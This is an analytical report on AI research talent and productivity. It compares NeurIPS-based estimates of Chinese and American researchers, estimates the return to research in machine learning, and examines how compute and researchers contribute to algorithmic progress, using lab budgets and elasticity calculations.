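| Digital Science | Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |

Chance may explain part of the difference between the two NeurIPS studies. In a sample of 4,000 people chosen independently, a share of 37 per cent has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. But co-authors often work in the same country. If they always did, the sample would be equivalent to only 600 independent observations, and the margin would be nearly 4 points, wide enough to include Carnegie's figure.

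The Economist also gives the shares working in Chinese and American organisations, while Carnegie gives the shares working in each country. A Microsoft researcher in Beijing could therefore count as American in The Economist's figures and Chinese in Carnegie's. Microsoft has placed nearly 30 per cent of its AI workforce in China, according to zhangxinyue (2025), a writer for the news site TMTPost. Counting by headquarters would lower China's share but raise America's, so it cannot explain why The Economist found lower figures for both.

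The two studies differ more on training. The Economist found that 51 per cent of authors took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Carnegie put the share at 57 per cent. The studies agree closely on retention, which The Economist puts at 68 per cent.

Digital Science gets a different result mainly because its definition of a researcher is much broader. MacroPolo notes that China's share of AI research tends to rise as a dataset grows and its standard for inclusion falls. Digital Science also counts students, who make up 47 per cent of AI researchers in China and about 30 per cent in the West, according to The Economist's report on the data. If those shares apply to the latest totals, excluding students leaves about 27,000 researchers in China and 9,800 in the United States, which reduces the ratio from 3.6 to 2.8.

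Digital Science's totals are an unreliable measure of growth. Its *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) puts the number of active researchers in China at 30,000, while 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, gives 51,000. An increase of 70 per cent in so short a time could reflect a change in definition as well as new researchers.

### Who is missing from the NeurIPS figures

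The Carnegie study covers only authors whom Ma and Yang could trace because they kept a detailed profile, so its 10,280 researchers are not a random sample. Among them, China leads the United States by 6.4 percentage points. The two countries would be level if the United States led by 4.3 points among the 60 per cent of authors who were not traced. This is unlikely, because China also leads by 5 points in The Economist's random sample.

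A more serious problem is that the sample over-represents universities relative to companies. According to Hindustan Times, Ma and Yang say that this affects the direction of their results for Europe but not for the United States or China. They may be right about researchers who publish, but neither NeurIPS study can include those who don't. The Economist suggests that Chinese researchers have more reason to publish, because universities often require papers at top conferences for promotion and Chinese companies tend to release their models openly. In the United States, leading researchers increasingly work in secretive frontier labs.

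A count of all research staff, including those who don't publish, could plausibly put the United States level with China or ahead. On the estimates above, China has about 1,640 more NeurIPS authors than the United States, and Anthropic alone may have between 800 and 2,700 research staff. However, some of Anthropic's staff do publish at NeurIPS, and Chinese companies also have researchers who never publish.

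Conference authorship is also a rough measure of ability. The study counts every traced author once, whether they led several papers or made a small contribution to one. Because NeurIPS accepts a fairly steady share of submissions, this group expands whenever researchers submit more papers. It grew 2.7-fold in three years, and the number of exceptional scientists surely did not grow that fast. For the 2022 conference, MacroPolo separately studied the 955 researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, roughly the top 2 per cent. Repeating that analysis for 2025 would test whether China's lead extends to the most highly rated work.

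Employers seem to value AI conference papers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to a top technology firm more strongly than a move to a university job. Firms may be rewarding the publications as a credential, as well as the ability they reflect.

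### Papers, citations and models

China's lead in AI is larger in published papers than in number of researchers. In 2024 it published as much AI research as the United States, Britain and the European Union combined, according to Digital Science, and received more than 40 per cent of the world's citations in the field. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* uses a wider definition and reports 273,900 Chinese AI publications that year, about 47 times the number of papers NeurIPS accepted worldwide in 2025. The underlying report focuses on the use of AI in science, so many of these papers probably apply existing methods to other fields.

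Sources differ on which country's research is cited more. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, reports that American publications and patents receive significantly more global citations than Chinese ones. This and Digital Science's figure could both be right if one source counts total citations and the other counts citations per paper or from abroad. A country that publishes many papers can receive the most citations in total even if its average paper gets few. MacroPolo avoids citation counts partly because survey papers attract many citations and some groups of authors agree to cite each other.

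Joint papers are another source of disagreement. MacroPolo's ranking of institutions divides each paper equally among its authors, so a paper by one researcher at Tsinghua and one at Stanford gives each university half a point. Giving each university a full point would count the paper twice. The choice matters because US-China papers tend to be influential. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* compared matched papers and found that the two countries had more impact together than when either worked without the other, though such collaboration remains rare.

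The United States still leads in the most capable models. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) called it the world leader in producing frontier models, and Ma and Yang describe American labs releasing the best models and Chinese developers following closely with models that anyone can download. The number of authors in a country is a weak guide to its position in frontier AI, because relatively few people build each model. The Economist identified 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, equivalent to about 6 per cent of the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States.

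A model's developers can come from universities outside the country where it was built. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the GPT-5 contributors had a degree from a Chinese institution, while none of the core contributors to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 had a degree from outside China.

### Why more researchers work in China

The expansion of Chinese universities is the best-supported explanation for the rise in Chinese-trained researchers. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网. The White House report found that the number of graduates in AI-related subjects was growing faster in China at both bachelor's and doctoral level. By 2025, nine of the ten most common undergraduate universities among NeurIPS authors were Chinese.

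The causes of higher retention are less certain. Ma argues that China now has a strong AI industry and that its pay has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The government also recruits researchers from abroad through the Qiming Plan, which offers salaries above 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned home rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025, according to The Economist.

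American policy has pushed in the same direction. Since 2020 the United States has restricted visas for Chinese graduate students with ties to institutions that support China's military. More recently, cuts to research funding and uncertainty over visas have worried applicants. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' links with China.

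According to The Economist's figures, the share of Chinese-trained authors who stayed in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 58 per cent in 2022, and then by another ten points by 2025. Most of the increase came before the latest funding cuts, which suggests that these recent American measures are not the main cause. The earlier visa restrictions could have contributed, but so could the pandemic's limits on travel and the growth of Chinese companies, and no study has separated their effects.

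Researchers already established in the United States have mostly stayed. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment found that 87 per cent of a sample of Chinese-born NeurIPS authors working there in 2019 were still there in 2025. China's gain has come mainly from new graduates who never left the country. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has had less success with foreigners, despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering large grants.

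## Estimating whether machine learning research has become less productive

Few people have tried to measure the productivity of machine learning research directly. The earliest attempts relied on test scores and the make-up of research papers. Later ones compare growth in research effort with growth in algorithmic efficiency. Their estimates of r, the return to research, range from well below 1 to well above it.

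### Test scores and team sizes

In his 2020 dissertation, Tamay Besiroglu used results on 93 machine learning benchmarks to measure progress and publication data to measure effort. He concluded that research productivity was falling.

Test scores are an awkward measure of progress because they have a ceiling. Suppose the best model's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent in two years, and from 80 to 90 per cent in the next two. The gain in points halves, but the error rate falls by half both times, so an analyst could report either a decline or steady progress. Higher scores also came partly from larger training runs, for which researchers deserve only some of the credit. Later studies mostly use algorithmic efficiency instead. Besiroglu also switched to it in the 2024 study with Erdil and colleagues.

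Another early approach was to look for signs of a growing burden of knowledge. An informal study of 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing AI journals and conferences, along with 1,422 prominent preprints, found that the average numbers of authors and references per paper rose over the decades to 2023. They rose faster among the preprints. Mathematics and economics show the same pattern.

This is weak evidence that AI research has become harder. Students now face pressure to publish more papers, and they can do so by joining each other's projects. Reference lists may have grown because reviewers expect more citations. A better test would check whether researchers publishing for the first time are getting older or more specialised. Even that would describe only one possible cause of falling productivity, not productivity itself, because it doesn't measure progress.

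### Chess engines

The best data in the study by Erdil and colleagues come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that its developers updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. Erdil and colleagues measured progress by converting gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, into savings in compute, counting a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured effort by the number of tests completed each day on the project's main testing platform, rather than by the number of people working on it.

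Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and effort by 23 per cent, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the full idea production function to 255 measurements of efficiency. In the best fit, λ was 0.39, β was 0.48 and r was only 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Two standard errors on either side give a range for r of roughly 0.5 to 1.1.

The two answers differ by a factor of three because Stockfish did not improve steadily. With an r of 0.83, effort that grows by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. If so, most of the observed growth was a temporary burst, helped by a sudden jump in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network to judge positions. Simple division treats the burst as permanent, so it overestimates r.

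Chess is also the only one of their cases with a statistically significant link between effort and progress. The link may not be causal, though, because developers could have run more tests when the engine already looked promising.

### Other kinds of software

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had little more than an average doubling time for efficiency. They measured effort as the number of different authors in the bibliographic database OpenAlex who had published on the subject. They used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in. Their starting range for r was wide, from 0.03 to 37, and each field supplied one observation to narrow it.

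SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources within fixed limits. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, and it is more efficient if it needs less experience to learn.

| Field and period | Efficiency doubles every | r by simple division | r, median estimate | 90% interval |
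|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

SAT solvers have the highest r even though their efficiency improved much more slowly than computer vision's. The figures imply that the number of authors working on SAT solvers grew by only about 9 per cent a year, while the number in computer vision nearly doubled each year. SAT solvers are also the only field in the table whose interval lies entirely above 1.

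That result rests on little evidence. Erdil and colleagues got the two-year doubling time by combining the two-year doubling of Moore's law with a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

The computer vision estimate depends heavily on how one measures efficiency. Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, tracked the compute needed to match one image classifier from 2012 and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months rather than every nine. With that slower rate and the same growth in authors, r would be about 0.8.

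Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended this kind of estimate to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of r across computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists the 90 per cent intervals as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include 1.

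Many works now use an r slightly above 1, but these values are not independent findings. The economic model *GATE* (2025) assumes a value of 1.25 for software, citing Erdil and colleagues. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, write that both their paper and the earlier Forethought report draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates. If the author counts or doubling times behind those estimates are wrong, all of these works share the error.

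### The calculation for language models

The most recent calculation, by Cunningham and colleagues in September 2026, uses simple division. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that research effort does too, so

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

Cunningham and colleagues get their figure for effort by assuming that the labs' staff and experimental compute both triple each year. Because the two grow at the same rate, the figure doesn't depend on how the labs divide their budgets between staff and compute, which outsiders don't know. The researchers leave out the work of AI systems because they think it probably still accounts for a small share of research spending.

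The threefold rate for efficiency comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training a language model. Other estimates differ widely. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also studied pre-training and found that efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier-sized models. Whitfill and colleagues (2025) put the rate at 3.5-fold for all stages of training together. According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Ho and colleagues (2025) placed many benchmarks on a single scale and found about sixfold growth. The highest figure is a best guess of tenfold growth for all stages of training, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

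The table repeats the calculation with each rate, keeping the growth of effort at threefold.

| Efficiency grows each year by a factor of | Source | What it covers | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, small models | 0.37 |
| 2.5 | Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, frontier-sized models | 0.83 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training | 1.00 |
| 3.5 | Whitfill and colleagues | All stages | 1.14 |
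| 6 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | Performance across many benchmarks | 1.63 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | All stages, best guess | 2.10 |

Direct comparisons between old and new models suggest values near the middle of the table. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 0.85. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models trained with about the same amount of compute, GPT-3 and the much newer gpt-oss-20b. The newer model does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies efficiency growth of two- to fivefold a year and an r between 0.6 and 1.5.

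### Which uncertainty matters most

The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort grows threefold a year, the top of the two- to threefold range in the estimates they cite for lab staff. Ho and Whitfill use a logarithmic rate of 0.85 for lab staff, or 2.3-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.3 if efficiency triples each year. The number of NeurIPS authors worldwide grew only 1.39-fold a year between 2022 and 2025. But counting the work of AI systems could push the growth of effort above threefold a year.

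Each column of the next table assumes a different rate of growth in effort.

| Annual growth in efficiency | Effort grows 1.39-fold | 2-fold | 3-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3-fold | 3.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 10-fold | 7.0 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |

The rate of efficiency improvement is a larger source of uncertainty than the growth in lab staff. Using the highest published efficiency rate instead of the lowest multiplies r by 5.7, whereas assuming twofold instead of threefold growth in lab staff multiplies it by only 1.6. Counting NeurIPS authors instead of lab staff changes r by a factor of 3.3, but that reflects a choice about whose effort to count rather than measurement error.

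Some combinations in the table make little sense. For example, the value of 7.0 comes from dividing the fastest estimate of the labs' progress by the growth of a group made up largely of academics, many of whom contributed nothing to that progress.

The tenfold rate raises a similar problem, because Epoch AI thinks that much of the gain in efficiency came from better training data rather than better algorithms. The labs buy much of this data from outside companies. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025. Counts of the labs' staff and chips leave out this work. If data accounts for half of all research spending and grows fivefold a year, while everything else triples, total effort grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.35 instead of 1.10, and r falls from 2.1 to 1.7.

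### Why efficiency is hard to measure

Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast efficiency grows, and their error ranges together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Each estimate requires a set of models with known release dates, test scores and training compute, but labs often keep the compute secret. Cunningham and colleagues describe the figures for models released since 2024 as especially uncertain.

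Benchmarks are also hard to use for tracking progress over long periods because models soon reach the top score. Analysts then have to switch to a harder test, so each series lasts only a few years. Some published trend lines are based on only a handful of models, and one such line implies that efficiency grew 30,000-fold in a year.

Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests, which exaggerates progress. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason through a problem before it answers. This omission understates progress, and Chan and colleagues give it as one reason the true r could be higher than published estimates.

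Statistical models of many systems at once avoid relying on a few data points, but they need stronger assumptions. Ho and colleagues (2024) assumed that all labs had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make their estimate of the growth rate much too low or much too high, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. In that case, r would be about 0.1 instead of 1, as low as Bloom and colleagues' figure for corn seed.

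### When effort and progress rise together

Even with perfect measurements, two series that both rise steadily contain little information about whether one causes the other. Erdil and colleagues reanalysed 67 years of data on the US economy from Bloom and colleagues and found a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and the level of productivity. Because the correlation is so close, the 67 observations are only about as informative as three for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity.

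The data on AI cover a shorter period. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assembles data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Anything else that grew quickly over those years, most obviously compute, would fit the rise in efficiency about as well as the number of researchers does.

Progress can also increase research effort. When language models started to impress investors, more money and people entered the field. A calculation that treats effort only as a cause of progress will therefore give the wrong r.

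### Delays and unsteady growth

Research takes time to affect released models, but this delay doesn't bias the estimate of r while staff growth is constant, because last year's growth rate was the same as this year's. It matters when growth changes. Suppose projects take a year to reach a released model, and a lab's staff used to double every year but has just begun to triple. If efficiency triples this year, it should be compared with the earlier doubling, which gives an r of 1.6, whereas comparing it with this year's staff growth would give 1.0.

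When progress isn't steady, the idea production function shows which way simple division errs. The growth rate of efficiency, g_A, itself changes at the rate

λ g_S − β g_A

where g_S is the growth rate of effort. If progress is speeding up, this expression is positive, so λ/β must be larger than g_A/g_S. The true r is then higher than simple division suggests. If progress is slowing down, as the fitted model implies for Stockfish, the true r is lower.

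It is unclear which of these cases applies to language models. Cunningham and colleagues describe the historical rate of progress as smooth and steady, which would make simple division reasonable. But the newer estimates of sixfold and tenfold growth are well above the older threefold one. Progress may have accelerated, or the newer studies may count more kinds of improvement. Telling these apart would require applying one method to both periods.

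More fundamentally, nobody knows how well the equation describes a field where efficiency triples each year. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested such models on technologies that improve by a few per cent a year.

### Two ways to read the evidence

By Bloom and colleagues' definition, research productivity at the frontier labs has almost certainly fallen. If effort triples every year while efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, productivity falls by two thirds each year. For productivity to stay constant, the growth rate of efficiency would also have to triple every year. Efficiency that tripled in the first year would then have to rise 27-fold in the second and nearly 20,000-fold in the third.

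A real acceleration in efficiency growth would make the estimated decline in productivity smaller but would not reverse it. Suppose efficiency growth rose from threefold to tenfold a year over three years. The logarithmic growth rate would have roughly doubled, but effort that tripled annually would have grown 27-fold, so productivity would still have fallen by a factor of 13. The decline is much less certain for researchers in general. If effort grew only as fast as the number of NeurIPS authors, the same acceleration would leave productivity about a fifth lower.

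The second reading compares r in AI with r elsewhere. For the US economy, r is between 0.25 and 0.32, so a doubling of research effort goes with a productivity rise of about 19 to 25 per cent. With an r of 1, a doubling of effort in AI goes with a doubling of efficiency. Returns to research therefore seem to diminish much more slowly in AI than in the economy as a whole, but faster than in computer chips, where Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5.

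This comparison favours AI somewhat, because labs deliberately work on efficiency, whereas productivity in the economy depends on many things researchers don't control. If the lowest efficiency rate in the table is correct, r is 0.37 and AI looks much like the rest of the economy. But that rate applies to small models, and the labs' research is mostly aimed at large ones.

The two readings are compatible. A lab will probably need more and more staff and compute to keep up its current pace, but more research should still bring large gains.

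The evidence is not good enough to show whether r is above or below 1. If effort triples, r is 0.83 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold and 1.14 when it grows 3.5-fold, and the errors in measuring efficiency are far larger than the gap between those growth rates. The distinction matters little for budgets, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems take over the research, because r would then help determine whether progress speeds up by itself.

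More years of the same data would help only a little, because effort and progress would probably keep rising together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and testing how much of the gain in efficiency comes from better data. Cunningham and colleagues have also asked labs to publish the training compute of models released since 2024, which would reduce the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

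## Separating the contribution of researchers from that of compute

OpenAI's computing power grew roughly fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its staff more than doubled each year over a similar period. When both inputs rise this steeply every year, the record of progress can't show how much each contributed.

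A formula in which progress depends only on compute can fit the record of AI progress as well as one in which it depends only on researchers. Their predictions differ only when one input stops growing. If a lab ran short of chips but kept hiring, the compute formula would predict a slowdown and the researcher formula would not.

Many claims that compute drives AI progress are about capability, which rises with larger training runs even without new ideas. Algorithmic efficiency excludes that effect, so the only compute whose contribution must be separated from that of researchers is the compute used for experiments.

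### Why a share of spending can equal an elasticity

Economists often infer how much an input matters from how much firms spend on it. Suppose a lab spends $80 million a year on experimental compute and $20 million on researchers. If the last dollar spent on compute produced more research than the last dollar spent on researchers, the lab could get more research from the same budget by moving money into compute. Once the lab can no longer gain by moving money between the two, the last dollar spent on either input produces the same amount of research.

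Adding 1 per cent to the lab's compute then costs $800,000, and adding 1 per cent to its staff costs $200,000. The extra compute costs four times as much, so it must produce four times as much research. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the two elasticities add up to 1, so they are 0.8 for compute and 0.2 for researchers, the same as their shares of spending.

Cunningham and colleagues give the general proof. Let R be research effort, X the quantity of one input and p its price. A lab that minimises its costs buys each input until

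p = μ × ∂R/∂X

where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort. Multiplying both sides by X gives the spending on that input, and dividing by total spending, which is μ × R, gives

share of spending = (∂R/∂X) × (X/R)

The right side is the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. The assumption that doubling every input doubles R is harmless, because the exponent λ in the idea production function separately accounts for duplicated work.

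The proof also assumes that the lab can buy as much compute as it wants at the going price. If suppliers ration chips, the lab buys less than it would like, and compute's share of spending understates its elasticity. Epoch AI describes compute supply as tight in 2026, with hourly rental prices up by about 30 per cent. Managers can also misjudge what their researchers need. Cunningham and colleagues accept this, but point out that spending shares would still show how valuable managers believe each input is.

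### A calculation that favours researchers

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used spending shares to explain five decades of AI research. Their formula is

Y = P × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where Y is the output of AI research, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers and P is everything else that affects productivity. They took the exponents from the US national accounts for 2017. In the industry called scientific research and development services, pay made up about 80 per cent of value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. They assigned the other 20 per cent to compute. For the whole US economy, the corresponding figure for capital is about 45 per cent.

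To measure K, they divided American investment in computers by the price of computing power and allowed for depreciation. L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts in US census data. They compared the formula with chess ratings, annual counts of AI papers and patents, results on one language test and one image test, and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

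Papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while computing power doubled about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk explain this difference by an exponent of 0.2 on compute. Each doubling of compute then multiplies output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so five doublings over ten years multiply output by two.

If growth in compute alone doubles output in ten years, either the number of researchers stayed constant or something offset their growth in number. Yet Douglas and Verstyuk's figures show this workforce growing faster than total US employment. If it grew by 5 per cent a year, labour would add 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the growth rate, and output would double every 6.3 years. For output to double every ten years instead, P would have to fall by about 4 per cent a year. Papers and patents mostly exceed the formula's predictions in the early decades and fall short in the last one, as they would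 if P were falling.

Benchmark results improved much faster than papers and patents grew, with the index doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has risen, so their series for K understates the compute available for AI. They cite Nvidia's revenue, which rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. The compute used to train leading models doubled every six months over those years. If all AI compute grew that fast, output would double every 2.5 years under the 5:1 rule, which is close to the observed rate.

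The formula explains 93 per cent of the variation in patents, 88 per cent in papers and 66 to 79 per cent in the benchmark measures. Douglas and Verstyuk didn't choose the exponents to fit these series, so this is better evidence than an ordinary fitted curve. But all the series trend upwards, and many other pairs of exponents would produce a similar slope. The two longest series, papers and patents, are also poor measures of progress, because the number produced depends heavily on how many people are writing them.

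### Spending at the frontier labs

The labs' own budgets show the opposite ranking, with more spent on compute than on researchers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on compute to serve customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Even if all of that had gone to researchers, compute would have made up 59 per cent of research and training costs.

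Other labs also spend more on compute than on people. Epoch AI estimates that compute accounts for 57 to 70 per cent of all spending at Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (reposted in Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, close to half of the $34 billion in total costs given in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

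The gap has since widened at Anthropic. Zvi reports that the company's 2026 stock market filing lists $7.3 billion in compute spending for 2025, slightly above Epoch AI's estimate. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra. This spending grew 4.3-fold in a year when staff grew 2.7-fold.

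Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter, or $7.4 million a year for each of its 5,300 employees. Even if only a third of that went to research, employees, including sales and office staff, would have to cost an average of about $2.5 million a year for spending on people to match spending on research compute.

### Which accounts to use

The two sets of accounts describe different kinds of research. The US industry total for 2017 covers commercial laboratories of all kinds, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Physics and biology laboratories may need expensive equipment, but few have costs like those of a company training a frontier model.

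Value added is also a misleading base for a company that rents its computers. Suppose a lab earns $5 billion, pays $4 billion to a cloud provider and $1 billion to its staff. National accounts treat the rented compute as a purchase from another industry, so the lab's value added is only $1 billion, all of which goes to staff. Douglas and Verstyuk's method would then give labour an elasticity of 1 and compute an elasticity of zero, although the lab spends four fifths of its money on compute. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so the method could badly understate compute's elasticity for them.

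For companies that own their computers, the bias is in the opposite direction. The 20 per cent that Douglas and Verstyuk assign to compute is whatever remains after pay, so it also includes profits and the cost of buildings and other equipment. They acknowledge that other inputs, such as energy, could make 20 per cent an upper limit.

The labs' budgets are a better guide to research on the efficiency of frontier models, because the labs do much of it. These budgets need adjusting, though, because part of the labs' research and training compute goes into finished models. The national accounts are better suited to the long history of papers and patents, because universities and small companies produced many of them with little compute.

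### How much compute goes on experiments

Cunningham and colleagues report an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went on final training runs, while the rest went on experiments. They add that other researchers found similar proportions at Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of language models.

By contrast, The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, which would make research 25 per cent of the combined total. The two sources may define training differently. For example, one might count a large trial run as training and the other as an experiment.

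Whether compute or staff is the larger research expense can depend on how much compute is counted as experimental. Suppose half of Anthropic's remaining $2.9 billion in spending in 2025, or $1.45 billion, paid for research staff. Compute would then make up 72 per cent of research spending if 90 per cent of the company's $4.1 billion in research and training compute was experimental, but only 41 per cent if a quarter of it was.

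Cunningham and colleagues cite an older estimate, from 2024, that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. This share falls between the two results, though the cost includes the final training run.

The next table shows what each share would mean for a lab whose experimental compute grows fourfold a year and whose research staff grows 2.5-fold. Research effort again grows at the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, and the last column assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

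| Compute's share of research spending | Part of the growth in effort due to compute | Return to research, r |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Douglas and Verstyuk) | 27% | 1.1 |
| 41% (a quarter of compute is experimental) | 51% | 1.0 |
| 72% (nine tenths of compute is experimental) | 80% | 0.9 |

Depending on the weights given to compute and staff, compute accounts for about a quarter to four fifths of the growth in effort, but r barely changes because both inputs are growing fast. The weights would matter much more if compute and staff began to grow at very different rates.

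### Measuring compute's contribution directly

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated the elasticities from data on individual models rather than company budgets. They collected 151 deep learning models for two computer vision tasks, published between 2012 and 2021, and recorded the compute used for each. To measure the human contribution, they trained a neural network to rate each team from its members' publication records and other information. They then tested how well compute and team quality predicted improvements over earlier models.

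Their results imply that deep learning research at a competitive company would be about five times as capital-intensive as current American research in science and engineering. Most spending on academic research in those fields goes to paying people. In 2020, equipment and software made up about 6 per cent of spending overall, and 14 to 15 per cent in chemistry, physics and materials science.

The study supports a larger role for compute than the 2017 national accounts suggest, but it measures the compute used for each published model and leaves out the experiments that led to it. A team can also raise its score by training a larger model with no new ideas, and the method attributes that gain to compute, so the estimate mixes capability with efficiency. The study also covers image recognition before the boom in language models, when a university group could still compete.

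### What the elasticity of substitution measures

Douglas and Verstyuk's formula holds the shares of spending on compute and labour constant. In reality, a lab may be able to use more of one input in place of the other. More researchers could design experiments carefully to avoid wasting chips, or more chips could let a small team try everything. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent.

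Suppose a lab spends equal amounts on researchers and compute, and then researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is 2, the lab will use four times as much compute per researcher, and compute's share of spending will rise from 50 to 67 per cent. If σ is 0.5, the lab will use 1.4 times as much, and compute's share will fall to 41 per cent. If σ is 1, as Douglas and Verstyuk's formula assumes, the shares will stay the same.

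The value of σ matters most when one input grows and the other doesn't. The table shows how much research the same lab could do if it added researchers but no compute.

| Number of researchers | Research effort if σ is 0.5 | Research effort if σ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many | 1.33 times | 1.46 times |
| 10 times as many | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 times | 30 times |

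Economists call researchers and compute complements when the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is below 1, and substitutes when it is above 1. With σ at 0.5, adding researchers alone could at most double the lab's research effort, because compute would become the bottleneck.

### Opposite answers from four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. If labs responded to cheaper compute by using much more of it per employee, researchers and compute must be good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found that labs did respond this way, and estimated σ at 2.58.

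Their other version of the calculation assumes that researchers need to test methods at close to the size of the best models. If a lab's research compute grows tenfold, but so does the compute needed to train a leading model, the lab can run no more full-size experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of full-size experiments a lab could run, and got a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

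The results differ because compute became cheaper while full-size experiments became more expensive. If leading models need four times as much compute each year and a dollar buys 30 per cent more of it, the cost of a full-size experiment roughly triples each year. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute over the period. That looks like substitution if the input is taken to be compute, which became cheaper, but like complementarity if it is taken to be full-size experiments, which became more expensive.

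Whitfill and Wu repeated both calculations with different data and methods.

| Version | σ, using total research compute | σ, using full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
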